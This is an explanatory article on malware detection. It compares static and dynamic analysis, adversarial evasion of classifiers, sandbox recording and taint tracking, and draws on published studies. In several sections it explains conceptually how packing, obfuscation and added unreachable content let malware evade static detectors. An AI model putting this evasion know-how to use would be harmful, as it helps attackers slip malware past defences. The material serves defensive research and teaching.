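# Dynamic analysis as a defence against static evasion in malware detection, and its limits

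## What do static and dynamic malware detectors examine?

Malware is software written to harm a computer or its users, for instance by encrypting their files for ransom or copying their passwords. A malware detector is a program that classifies other programs as malicious or harmless. It can use static analysis, which examines a program's file without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program and examines what it does. Dynamic analysis often takes place in a sandbox, which is an isolated, monitored machine, real or simulated, where malware can run without harming anyone.

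An attacker can often rework a malicious file so that a static detector no longer recognises it, without changing what the program does. Dynamic analysis examines the program's behaviour as it runs, so this kind of reworking should not help the attacker evade it. This holds only if the program shows its harmful behaviour during the run and the detector responds to that behaviour rather than to some incidental feature of the sandbox.

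### One file's way through the defences

Suppose a Windows user receives an email with a program attached. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen et al., 2024) reconstructs the usual chain of checks on such a file from what vendors such as Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks publish about their products, since the actual systems are proprietary. If one check is inconclusive, the file goes on to the next.

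Detectors check blocklists and signatures first. A blocklist holds the fingerprints of known malicious files. A signature is a short sequence of bytes that an analyst has identified as distinctive of a known sample. Both rarely flag harmless files, but they are of little use against malware that nobody has seen before. The next check is a static machine-learning classifier, which computes a score from the file's contents. It makes more mistakes, but it can recognise new files that resemble known malware. None of these checks runs the file. Vendors put them first because they use fewer resources and are safer than execution, and according to Kaya and colleagues, they are enough to classify most files.

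If the attachment gets past them and the user clicks on it, the program runs for the first time on the user's own machine. If it is malware, that machine is now infected. The remaining defence is behavioural monitoring. Security software on the endpoint (a computer or phone in ordinary use) records the program's actions as they happen and uses the record to judge whether the program is malicious. If it decides that it is, it can quarantine the program, delete files or raise an alert. Kaya and colleagues, who measured how far such judgements deteriorate outside the sandbox, call this stage the last line of defence.

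Some security products run a program in isolation before it can run normally on the user's computer. Microsoft lists among the engines of its Defender Antivirus an emulator, which simulates running a program to see how it would behave, and a cloud service that "detonates" suspicious files in a sandbox. A related feature, "block at first sight", can briefly stop a file from opening until the cloud returns a verdict. This seems to contradict Kaya and colleagues, who consider it infeasible to run a file in a sandbox before the user may open it, because of the delay. Both accounts can be right if only a few files are held back. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes such a system, in which fast checks on the user's machine deal with the vast majority of files and slower checks deal only with the few that remain. So a program usually runs first on the user's computer. A doubtful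 one may run first in an emulator or sandbox, but this happens to few files because running them takes time and computing resources.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributes. In March 2026, the independent testing organisation tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent malware samples. Scanning caught 91.2% of the samples on average without an internet connection, and 96.8% with the vendors' cloud services available. The testers then ran whatever the scans had missed and counted a success if the product prevented or reversed all of the malware's changes. This raised the average to 99.79%, which means that products stopped about 300 of the roughly 320 files that had got past the scans. Behavioural monitoring may not account for all of these, since the products could still use their cloud services at that stage. The scanning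 figures are also slightly lower than they would be on an unfiltered collection, because the testers removed samples that every product had detected.

### What each kind of detector reads

A classifier works on features, which are numbers computed from the item being classified. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a current static example, a classifier built for its public collection of malicious and harmless files. The classifier turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. Some come from the headers, the part of the file that Windows uses to load the program into memory. Others record whether the file contains any of 76 strings or string patterns that might hint at its purpose, such as web addresses and file paths. Byte statistics measure how often each possible byte value occurs and the bytes' entropy, a measure of randomness that is high in compressed or encrypted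 data. Further numbers describe the certificate with which a publisher signs a program and the errors that occur when software parses a malformed file.

Static classifiers also commonly use the list of imported functions, the operating-system routines that the file declares it will use. Some also analyse the code itself to extract a function call graph, which shows which functions can call which others. The graph comes closer to describing what the program does, but it shows only possible calls because the program has not been run.

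Much of this evidence is indirect. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), a study of what static classifiers rely on, uses nine families of such features and points out that many header fields reflect the compiler and build tools and have little to do with the programmer's intent. Byte patterns often reflect packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until the program runs. Packing is common in malware but also has legitimate uses. A classifier that treats it as a sign of malware will often be right, even though packing is not itself harmful.

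A dynamic detector reads an execution trace, the ordered record of what a program did in one run. The basic entries are system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. These calls, and similar calls to Windows functions, show which files the program changed, which processes it started, which machines it contacted over the network, and what it read or wrote in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

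Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026), in *What Malware Actually Does*, give a simple example of how a trace becomes features. They ran Windows programs in CAPE, an open-source sandbox, and restored the machine to a clean state before each run. They represented CAPE's report on each run as a network of processes, files, registry keys, network addresses and Windows functions, with links for events such as one process starting another. They computed 55 numbers from each network, nearly all counts or ratios of counts. The most informative was the number of links between processes and the functions they called, followed by the number of registry reads.

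A dynamic classifier may also end up with a row of numbers, and these can be misleading too. Harmless programs, for example, routinely read the registry. Andam and colleagues also caution that their malware came from one repository and their harmless programs from four other sources, so some differences between the two groups may have more to do with the files' origins than with malice. Dynamic features do have the advantage of measuring things the program did.

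### Two error rates, and why one per cent is a lot

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malware that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs that it wrongly flags. A classifier gives each program a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more malware through, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. The classifier of Joyce and colleagues detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate.

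One per cent sounds small. But suppose that a company's computers encounter 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones. One per cent of the harmless files is 10,000 false alarms, ten for each malicious file that exists. At a detection rate of 94.48% the detector also raises about 945 correct alarms, so of some 10,945 alarms in all, fewer than 9% are real. In general, with $M$ malicious and $H$ harmless files, a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

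$$\frac{dM}{dM + fH}.$$

When $H$ is a thousand times $M$, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $f$ is tiny. Cutting $f$ to 0.1% would still leave 1,000 false alarms, about as many as the correct alarms.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. He described the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare attacks are. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, thinks the field has yet to learn this lesson, and estimates that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raise false alarms on around 1% of harmless events. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

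A detector can score well on a balanced test and still be impractical where malware is rare. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs. It caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. In the company above, the same rates would mean 88,000 false alarms and 962 correct ones. Saul and colleagues judged the method impractical on its own for this reason.

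Each false alarm wastes an analyst's time or stops a user from opening a working program. AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can cause as much trouble as an infection, and lowers a product's award for them. The 20 products it tested each raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on the same set of clean files.

### Learning from labelled files

A machine-learning classifier learns to recognise malware from examples, without anyone specifying what malware looks like. In supervised learning, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it, a training algorithm receives correctly labelled examples and adjusts a model to reduce a measure of its errors. The finished model then labels files it was not trained on.

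Joyce and colleagues labelled their files using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded files that met neither condition, which left about 3.2 million files from 64 weeks. They trained the detector on the first 52 weeks, using an algorithm that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree sorts a file by a succession of tests on its features and adds a little to its score. They then tested the detector on the last 12 weeks, which matches real use, where a detector always faces files newer than the ones it learned from.

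The 94.48% comes from this procedure and is probably somewhat inflated. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise against removing files with uncertain labels from a test, since a deployed detector cannot skip them. Joyce and colleagues also supplied a harder test set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. On the ordinary test files, a randomly chosen malicious file got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. With the harder malware, this fell to 95.4%, so wrong orderings became about fifteen times as common.

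A classifier can also learn to detect something other than malice, even when its training labels are correct. Arp and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, using harmless apps from the Google Play store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. It detected 96.4% of the malware. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play as well, the rate fell to 84.6%. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play. The classifier had partly learned to distinguish between app stores. This reduces training error as well as learning to detect malice does, as long as an app's store correlates with whether it is malicious in the training data.

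### Adversarial examples

If a classifier has learned to rely on features that merely accompany malicious behaviour, an attacker can change those features and keep the behaviour. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gives the wrong answer, although the input remains the same in every way that matters. The attacker may know the model in full (a white-box attack) or may only be able to submit inputs and observe the verdicts (a black-box attack). NIST reports that black-box methods often succeed with fewer than a thousand queries. It also cites a universal evasion attack against a commercial malware detection model from the security company Cylance. Researchers demonstrated that attack, and it did not lead to attacks in the wild.

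Most of the theory was developed for images. The attacker alters many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, which changes the classifier's answer. The alterations have to be small because the picture counts as the same only if it looks the same to a person.

An altered program must still run and do what its author wants, but the changes can be visible because no one inspects the bytes by eye. This is stricter than the image case in that altering a single byte in the wrong place can make a program crash, and NIST notes that methods designed for images tend to produce unworkable results when researchers transfer them to data with such constraints. The limit on size is far looser, since a behaviour-preserving edit, which changes the file but not what the program does, can be as large as the attacker likes. Some defences for images rely on changes being small. Randomised smoothing,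 for example, takes the most common verdict over many noisy copies of an input, and it can guarantee that verdict only against changes below a certain size.

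## Why can a file change enough to fool a static detector and still behave the same?

A program's file contains a lot of data that doesn't affect what the program does. For example, every Windows program carries a header for DOS, the system that preceded Windows. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) point out in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* that modern programs need only two values from this header. The code does affect what the program does, but it could be written in many other ways and produce the same result. Static features depend on both the code and the unneeded data, so they can change a great deal while the program's behaviour stays the same.

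Attackers exploit this in several ways. Packing hides the code until the program runs. Obfuscation rewrites the code to make it hard to follow. An adversarial edit changes the file in whatever way will alter a particular classifier's output. Attackers can combine these techniques, but they change different things in the file and leave different traces when the program runs.

### Packing

A packed program contains compressed or encrypted code and a routine that restores it in memory. Packing hides most of what a static detector could have read about the original code, but how much remains readable depends on the packer. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues applied nine widely used packers to about 50,000 Windows programs and found that most packers leave some information readable. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library that the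 original program used. Such remnants allowed a classifier trained and tested on files from a single packer to work fairly well. Depending on the packer, it wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 10% of harmless programs and missed between 2.7% and 9% of malware.

These remnants need not have anything to do with behaviour, and the classifier often failed on packers it had not been trained on. Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested on that packer's files. The false-positive rate stayed below 18% for six packers but reached 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. A classifier trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware that a security company had collected from its customers and other sources. This test is more realistic because malware authors often write their own packers. The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program.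 Once they removed file size and entropy from the features, a classifier did no better than chance on files packed with it.

Aghakhani and colleagues also measured how often a classifier errs when it treats packing itself as a sign of malware. They trained one on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. It wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, against 2.6% of unpacked ones. In 2019 they submitted packed programs to six commercial products on VirusTotal that relied on machine learning and static features. These products flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless ones, depending on the product and the packer. Flagging every packed file is unworkable, because the researchers found packing in up to 50% of harmless files as well as in 75% of malware.

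Packing leaves the original program intact, because its code has to return to executable form before it can run. Aghakhani and colleagues checked this by running the packed and original versions in Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox, and comparing their network activity, file and registry changes, and calls to Windows functions. Of the 341,444 packed files, 94.56% showed the original behaviour. Packing may have damaged some of the remaining 18,600 or so, and others may have run differently the second time.

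Even when a packed program behaves like the original, its execution trace can differ, because the routine that restores the program also runs and can add entries. For instance, the researchers' packer starts the original program as a new process, which a sandbox would normally record. Demetrio and colleagues therefore count packing among the edits that can change a program's execution trace while preserving its purpose.

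### Obfuscation

An obfuscated program's code can still be read, but its meaning is hard to work out. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a method that replaces fixed values in the code with calculations that always produce those values when the program runs. Such a value might be the place in the code where execution continues. An analyser that cannot work out the value cannot tell what the program does next or which library functions it calls. In one version of the method, working out the value exactly means solving an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

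Moser and colleagues applied this to three worms, which are malicious programs that spread by copying themselves, and tested the results with four commercial scanners. Two scanners missed all three worms. The other two missed one each and caught the rest because their signatures included bytes from the worms' data, with or without bytes from their code. The researchers also tested a more advanced research tool that looked for code with which a program copies its own file. Simple rewriting should not have fooled this tool, since it searched for what the code does rather than particular bytes. It detected all three original worms but none of the obfuscated versions.

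The rewritten programs mostly still worked. Moser and colleagues rewrote 93 standard Linux utilities, which then passed all 210 checks in the utilities' own test script. Of 774 programs rewritten on another Linux machine, 11 crashed. The rewritten Windows Calculator gave correct answers but crashed on division by zero. Without a proof that an edit preserves behaviour, tests show only that it does so for the inputs tried. Processor-intensive programs also took about 50% longer on average after rewriting, a side effect that a sufficiently detailed trace would contain.

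Moser and colleagues concluded that most obfuscation becomes ineffective once the code runs, and that malware analysis should centre on dynamic techniques. They reached this conclusion by reasoning, as they had tested only static tools.

### Edits aimed at a classifier

Packing and obfuscation conceal the malicious code, whereas an adversarial edit can leave it visible and add enough other material to outweigh it. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, found that many published attacks calculate feature values that would fool the classifier but do not produce a working program with those values. Turning the values back into a file is difficult because many files may share them, and some of those files will not run or will have lost the malicious logic. Park and Yener see no immediate threat in feature values alone. Such attacks also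 provide no evidence about behaviour, because there is no file to run.

Demetrio and colleagues did produce complete files. They took 500 malicious Windows programs and added content from harmless ones, which never runs in the edited files. One classifier they attacked normally detected 95% of malware, but it detected 14% after the most effective version of the attack. They also submitted 200 edited files to VirusTotal, where the average number of products that detected each file fell from about 47 to about 35, out of 70. Adding random bytes alone reduced it to about 41, so nearly half of that drop required no knowledge of any classifier.

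Static detectors can be fooled even when they read a program's function call graph, which describes its code and not merely its bytes. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attacked such detectors by adding function calls that never run, which changed the graph without changing what the app does. In experiments with over 44,000 Android apps and 32 target models, the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on average.

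Higher accuracy did not protect a detector from the attack. Li and colleagues trained one detector on apps from successively longer periods, each time testing it on apps from the following year. Its accuracy on unedited apps rose from 92.9% to 95.5%, but the attack succeeded every time.

### Why the trace should stay the same

Suppose an app's function call graph contains 8 calls to network functions and 2 calls to display functions, and a crude detector flags any app in which network calls make up more than half of the total. Network calls make up 80% of this app's total, so the detector flags it. The attacker then adds 10 display calls that never run. The graph now contains 8 network calls and 12 display calls, so the network share falls to 40% and the app passes.

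If both versions run and each of the original calls executes exactly once, both traces contain 8 network calls and 2 display calls. A detector that applies the same rule to the traces flags both versions.

A static detector can sometimes ignore the 10 added calls, because some code is plainly unreachable. But no method can decide for every program whether a given piece of code will ever run. Executing the program shows which code is used, but only in that run.

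The argument can be put formally. Let $T(p,e)$ be the trace that program $p$ produces in environment $e$. The environment includes everything outside the program that can affect the run, such as the files on the machine, the user's input, the time and the replies from the network. Let $D$ be a detector that reads only the trace, and let $p'$ be the edited program. Then

$$T(p',e)=T(p,e)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(T(p',e))=D(T(p,e)).$$

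The proof relies only on the fact that a function gives the same output for the same input, so it holds regardless of how the detector works, how large the edit is or how much the attacker knows about the detector.

The hard part is meeting the conditions, since the traces from before and after the edit must match at the level of detail that the sandbox records. Suppose an edit makes the program read some data from a different memory address. A trace that lists only the names of system calls will stay the same, but one that includes addresses will change. Or suppose an attacker adds a megabyte of unused content to a worm. When the worm copies its own file, it writes an extra megabyte, and a trace that includes file sizes will record the difference. A more detailed trace therefore gives the detector more evidence about the program, but also makes it more likely that an edit will change the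 trace.

The detector must also use no static input. If it reads the file as well as the trace, an edit to the file can change its verdict even when the trace stays the same. This is a drawback of combining the two kinds of analysis, which Aghakhani and colleagues recommend because malware can also evade sandboxes. Static information can also get in by accident. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) uses a dynamic detector called Nebula, which reads reports from an emulator. Those reports can include hashes, or short fingerprints, of parts of the program's file. A hash changes whenever the bytes do, even if the program behaves the same, so Nebula filters out hashes as well as memory addresses.

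In practice, two runs of the same unedited program often differ because the environment is never exactly the same twice, so the argument holds only in a weaker form. If the original and edited programs are equally likely to produce any given trace, a dynamic detector is equally likely to flag either one, although its verdicts on a particular pair of runs may differ.

The verdict can still be wrong. A dynamic detector that misses the original malware will also miss the edited version, and a detector that labels every program harmless satisfies the formula.

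### Has anyone tested this?

Li and colleagues write that their attack does not affect dynamic analysis because it does not change the malware's information flow, the path that data takes through the running program. They did not test this on a dynamic detector. Their reasoning is sound for a detector that judges information flow alone, for example through taint tracking, which labels data at its source and follows the label. It does not automatically extend to detectors that use other evidence. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar also warn, in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, that taint tracking runs into several difficulties when the program is itself malicious.

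In a test of 50 pairs of original and edited apps on a simulated Android device, the two apps in each pair looked and performed the same. Log messages confirmed that none of the added calls ran, but some of the code surrounding them did. A trace of every instruction would therefore differ between the two versions, while a trace of system calls might well be the same.

Demetrio and colleagues concede even more plainly that their attack is "clearly not effective" against detectors that use dynamic features. They too inferred this from the design of the edits, without running the edited files in a sandbox, and they present not needing to do so as an advantage of their method.

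*Impact of Code Obfuscation on Android Malware Detection* (Bacci, Bartoli and colleagues, 2018) provides some direct evidence for obfuscation on Android. The researchers compared a static and a dynamic detector on 3,500 harmless and 3,500 malicious apps, then applied eight obfuscation techniques to each malicious app. The static detector counted short sequences of instructions in the code. The dynamic detector counted sequences of three system calls, ignoring their arguments, while the app ran for up to a minute on a real phone with simulated taps. Because runs vary, the researchers recorded ten for each app.

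| Malware used in training | Detector | Harmless apps wrongly flagged | Original malware missed | Obfuscated malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | Static | 3.7% | 2.6% | 89.8% |
| Original only | Dynamic | 9.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Original and obfuscated | Static | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Original and obfuscated | Dynamic | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The first two rows are consistent with the argument: obfuscation made the static detector nearly useless and barely affected the dynamic one. Bacci and colleagues describe the traces of the original and obfuscated apps as very similar, which was evidently close enough for this detector. The researchers write that they split each app's ten traces randomly between the training and test data, which may have inflated the dynamic detector's results. If the detector had already learned from other runs of the same app, recognising an obfuscated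 copy would be easier than recognising new malware.

Aghakhani and colleagues doubt the result in the third row, where a static detector trained on obfuscated malware missed almost none of it. If the result held, there would be less need for dynamic analysis. But the training data contained no obfuscated harmless apps, so the detector may have learned to recognise obfuscation. The false-positive rate in the table would not reveal this, because the harmless test apps were not obfuscated either. Whether static detectors can withstand obfuscation was still an open question five years later. *On the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Features against App Obfuscation* (Molina-Coronado, 2023) notes that simple changes evade many Android security products, while other researchers present their static detectors as resilient to obfuscation.

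Ponte and colleagues, three of whom had helped design the Windows attack of Demetrio and colleagues, observed that edits aimed at a classifier should in theory leave execution traces unchanged, but that nobody had investigated this. To test it directly, they used a series of detectors that, like the usual chain of checks in commercial products, starts with signatures, continues with two static classifiers and ends with a behavioural detector, Nebula. They took 1,000 malicious files that one of the static classifiers detected, applied the attack to them, and ran the edited files through the whole series.

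The series resisted the attack better because the attack left byte patterns in the edited files that matched signatures the original files had not matched, not because of dynamic analysis. The attack also defeated some signatures that apply only to files of a certain size. Nebula's scores fell. Ponte and colleagues explain that the added content moves what was already in the file, so the running program retrieves it from different addresses. Some effect of the edit must have reached Nebula despite the filters, since identical input would have produced identical scores.

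This is a poor test of dynamic analysis in general. Nebula relies on an emulator, which uses fewer resources than a full sandbox but fails more often, and it could not process 45% of the files in the collection from which the malware came. Even before the attack, it detected only 41% of the malware in that collection. A lower score also changes the verdict only if it crosses the threshold. Still, the result shows that an edit to unused parts of a file can affect a detector meant to rely only on behaviour. The detector of Bacci and colleagues may have avoided the problem because it used only the names and order of system calls, which a shifted address does not change.

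## How does a dynamic detector record and judge a running program?

How well a dynamic detector ignores behaviour-preserving edits depends on what the sandbox records and what the classifier does with the record.

### From a clean machine to a trace

*Malrec* (Severi, Leek and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) describes a sandbox that recorded Windows malware for two years, taking 100 samples a day at random from a feed supplied by internet providers and antivirus companies. Each run started from a snapshot, a saved state of a clean virtual machine, so that changes made by one sample could not affect the next. The sandbox copied the sample onto this machine and set the clock, since many network protocols fail when the clock is wrong. It then simulated the key presses that start the program, and stopped recording ten minutes later.

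Some programs wait for a user to act, so the sandbox regularly looked for buttons with text such as "OK", "Yes" or "I agree" and clicked them. Even so, about 5% of the recordings contain no instructions from the malware itself, because the program crashed on starting or lacked some component, which leaves a detector with nothing to judge. Old samples also tend to do less than new ones, because the servers that send them commands have gone offline.

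The sandbox's setup can affect the data it records. About 150 days into the project, the number of previously unseen pieces of code per sample jumped. Severi and colleagues traced the jump to a new snapshot, which they had taken when they turned off mouse acceleration so that the automatic clicks would land in the right place. If they had run malware on one snapshot and harmless programs on the other, a classifier could have learned to tell the snapshots apart, much as the Android classifier described earlier learned to tell app stores apart.

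After a run, the sandbox usually turns its record into a text report. The classifier uses this report or numbers computed from it. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) names ANY.RUN, Joe Sandbox and VMRay as popular sandboxes alongside CAPE and Cuckoo.

### Where the recorder sits

A recorder can run inside the operating system, alongside the program it monitors. The one used in *Robust and Effective Malware Detection through Quantitative Data Flow Graph Metrics* (Wüchner, Ochoa and Pretschner, 2015) intercepts calls to Windows functions. Its entries are easy to interpret because a call to write to a file, for example, specifies the file and the number of bytes. But malware on the same machine may detect the recorder or tamper with it, and the recorder misses anything the program does without calling the monitored functions. Malware in the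 kernel, the core of the operating system, can operate below the level at which such a recorder intercepts calls.

An emulator imitates the processor in software. Every instruction passes through it, so it can record each instruction and every byte read or written. But a processor works with memory addresses and disk blocks rather than files and processes, so the recorder has to work out which file or process each one belongs to. *Panorama* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2007) used a forensic tool to match disk blocks to files. To learn which program occupied which part of memory, it placed a small module inside Windows on the emulated machine, and protected the module's code from changes by guarding it from outside that machine.

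Antivirus products use much lighter emulators. Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) collected the data for *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* with a commercial engine that emulates a file before the real operating system runs it. The engine logs the program's function calls and searches the emulated memory for text. This search can recover text that packing made unreadable in the file.

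The third place for a recorder is in the hypervisor, the software beneath a virtual machine that lets it use the real processor. The program runs at close to normal speed. The hypervisor can read the machine's memory from outside and pause it at chosen events, such as system calls, but it cannot log every instruction without losing that speed. Like an emulator, it also has to reconstruct files and processes from raw memory. Yin and colleagues mention a system that runs the machine on the real processor and switches to emulation only while the processor handles data of interest.

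Detailed recording can also slow a program down so much that its network connections time out and it may behave differently. Severi and colleagues avoided this by separating the run from the analysis. During the run, their emulator saved only a starting snapshot and the inputs it could not recompute later, such as key presses and network data. Researchers can use these to replay the run instruction by instruction, adding whatever slow analysis they want. The 66,301 usable recordings take up 1.3 terabytes, or about 20 megabytes each. Another 3.4% of the original recordings failed to replay. A replay cannot contact the outside world, so researchers can run it on an ordinary computing cluster. However, it only repeats the original run, so it cannot reveal any behaviour that the program did not show the first time.

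### From the trace to a verdict

The simplest way to judge a program's recorded behaviour is with a rule written by an analyst, such as "flag any program that reads the browser's saved passwords and then connects to an unknown server". Rules are easy to check and explain, but someone has to write them. Saul and colleagues used a language model to write rules from a small set of labelled malware. Their full system takes a majority vote among these rules, a language model that reads the sandbox report directly, and a static classifier. If the report contains nothing copied from the file, a behaviour-preserving edit can change only the static classifier's vote, which affects the verdict only when the other two disagree.

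A second method counts short sequences of calls, known as n-grams. For example, a program that makes the calls *open, read, send, close* produces two sequences of three: *open, read, send* and *read, send, close*. Stokes and colleagues made a yes-or-no feature from every triple and from every combination of a function with a particular parameter value. From the tens of millions of possible features, they kept the 50,000 most informative about whether a file was malicious. Because the method does not account for what the calls are for, it is sensitive to their exact order. Adding one harmless call between *read* and *send* would remove both of the original triples.

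Sequence models process the report in order, much like a text. *Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) compares several. One, Neurlux, splits the raw report at the spaces and keeps a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Its neural network combines layers that pick out short local patterns with layers that carry information forward along the sequence.

Nebula first cleans the report, keeping only function calls with their arguments and results, file operations, network connections and registry accesses. It also replaces details that vary but carry little meaning. A particular internet address becomes a marker for "public address" or "private address", and a user's name in a file path becomes a marker for "user". This cleaning limits the size of the vocabulary. In one collection of emulator reports, Trizna and colleagues counted nearly 8 million distinct words before discarding any fields and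 about 2.5 million afterwards. Words that appear in only one report don't help a classifier recognise new programs, though they can help it memorise that report. The cleaned text goes to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which can relate any word in the text it reads to any other, however far apart they are. Because labelling reports takes a lot of work, the researchers also tried training the model on 80% of the reports without labels. With labels for only the remaining 20%, it then matched models trained with all the labels.

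Graphs discard all or nearly all information about order. For example, Andam and colleagues built networks of processes, files and functions from CAPE reports, and Magpie links each call to the system objects named in its parameters. In *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization*, Baral, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticise such detectors for mostly reducing a whole run to one row of numbers, which makes it hard to trace a verdict back to the code responsible.

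An analyst can ask a language model for its reasons, but the model may misread the report of a program's run. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests how well models read such reports by giving them logs of malware runs and asking multiple-choice questions. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct option and no wrong ones.

### Following the data

Most of these classifiers use a record of what passes between a program and the operating system. Such a record may show that an app read the address book and later sent 200 bytes to a server, but not whether those bytes contained anything from the address book.

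Taint tracking is meant to show whether sensitive data leaves a running program. It needs a list of sources, where sensitive data enters and receives a label; propagation rules for how labels spread as the program works on the data; and a list of sinks, such as the network connection, where data leaves and the tracker checks for labels.

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, set out the rules formally for Android. Write $\tau(v)$ for the set of labels on a variable $v$. The main rules are:

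| What the program does | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| Sets $a$ to a fixed value | $\tau(a) \leftarrow \emptyset$ |
| Copies $b$ to $a$ | $\tau(a) \leftarrow \tau(b)$ |
| Computes $a$ from $b$ and $c$ | $\tau(a) \leftarrow \tau(b) \cup \tau(c)$ |
| Looks up $a$ as entry $i$ of table $t$ | $\tau(a) \leftarrow \tau(t) \cup \tau(i)$ |

Suppose an app reads the phone number 5550142 from the address book. The tracker treats the address book as a source, so it labels the number "contacts". The app copies the number to another variable, and the copy gets the same label. The app then encodes the copy by adding 3 to each digit, which gives 8883475. The 3 has no label, but the digits do, so the result is also labelled "contacts". The app joins this result to the text "id=" and sends it to a server. At the network connection, the tracker finds the label and reports that contact data has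 left the phone. A search of the outgoing traffic for 5550142 would have missed the leak because the app had encoded the number.

The app could also encode the number with a table that turns 5 into K, 0 into R and so on. The letter K comes from the table and has no label of its own, so the last rule includes the label of the position looked up. Harmless software also commonly uses such tables, for example to convert between upper and lower case.

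If the attacker gives the app's functions meaningless names, including the one that encodes the number, the labels stay the same because the rules don't depend on names. The attacker cannot rename the address book or the phone's network library, because they belong to the operating system. Adding a hundred calls that never run, as in the attack on function call graphs, doesn't change the labels either, because those calls move no data. If some of the added calls did run but worked on other data, the tracker would follow that data too, and the path from the address book to the server would still be there.

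The tracker reports flows of data, but someone still has to decide whether a flow is malicious. For example, a messaging app may upload contacts because its user asked it to find friends.

### Two working systems

To judge an unknown program, Panorama, the system of Yin and colleagues, runs it while a script handles data that the program has no legitimate reason to access. The script acts as a user on an emulated Windows machine. It types a document, enters a password, visits websites and lists the files in a folder, always using trusted programs, while the unknown program runs in the background. Panorama labels everything the script types or receives, then tracks the labels byte by byte through memory, disk and network, across all programs, including Windows itself.

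The result is a graph of where each kind of data went. For one password thief, it led from the keyboard to the Windows login process, from there to a module belonging to the thief, and on to a log file. Three policies turn such graphs into verdicts:

- The unknown program must not touch typed text, passwords or certain kinds of network traffic meant for others.
- It may read web pages, web addresses and documents, but must not save them or send them on.
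- It must not intercept the folder listings, which some malware does to hide its own files.

Panorama can track a program's code even when the program is packed. It gives the code a special label, which passes to anything the code produces. When a packed program restores its hidden code in memory, the restored code inherits the label, so Panorama still recognises it as part of the program.

Yin and colleagues tested 42 malicious and 56 harmless programs. Panorama caught all of the malware and wrongly flagged three harmless programs. Two were personal firewalls, which inspect all network traffic just as a malicious eavesdropper would. The third was a browser accelerator that fetched web pages in advance and stored them. With a sample this small, catching all 42 is still compatible with missing up to about 7% of such malware in general. The test also covered only malware that spies on data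 or hides itself, which is what the policies describe. A program that secretly mines cryptocurrency would break none of the policies.

The researchers also examined Google Desktop, a search tool for a user's own files. With its default settings, it stored information from web pages and documents locally and sent none of it out during 12 hours of observation. When a feature for searching across several computers was switched on, it sent information derived from those pages and documents to Google over an encrypted connection, as its privacy policy stated. Encryption did not hide this because the labels stayed on the data as it was encrypted.

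Panorama was far too slow for a device in use. TaintDroid kept fewer labels, which made tracking fast enough to run on a real phone. Android apps at the time ran in an interpreter, a program that carries out an app's code one instruction at a time, and Enck and colleagues modified it to store labels next to each variable. A file, a list of values or a message between apps has one set of labels for all its contents, so once one entry in a list is sensitive, every entry is treated as sensitive.

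The TaintDroid researchers picked 30 apps at random from 358 popular ones that could use the internet as well as the phone's location, camera or microphone, and tested them by hand. TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections. The researchers inspected the traffic and found no false labels, although they could not rule out missed ones. They judged 37 of the connections clearly legitimate, such as sending a location to download a map. The other 68 came from 20 of the apps, and 15 apps had sent the user's location to advertising companies. One app sent only a hash of the phone's identification number, and TaintDroid flagged that too. The later journal version of *TaintDroid* reports potential misuse in a similar share of the apps tested in 2012.

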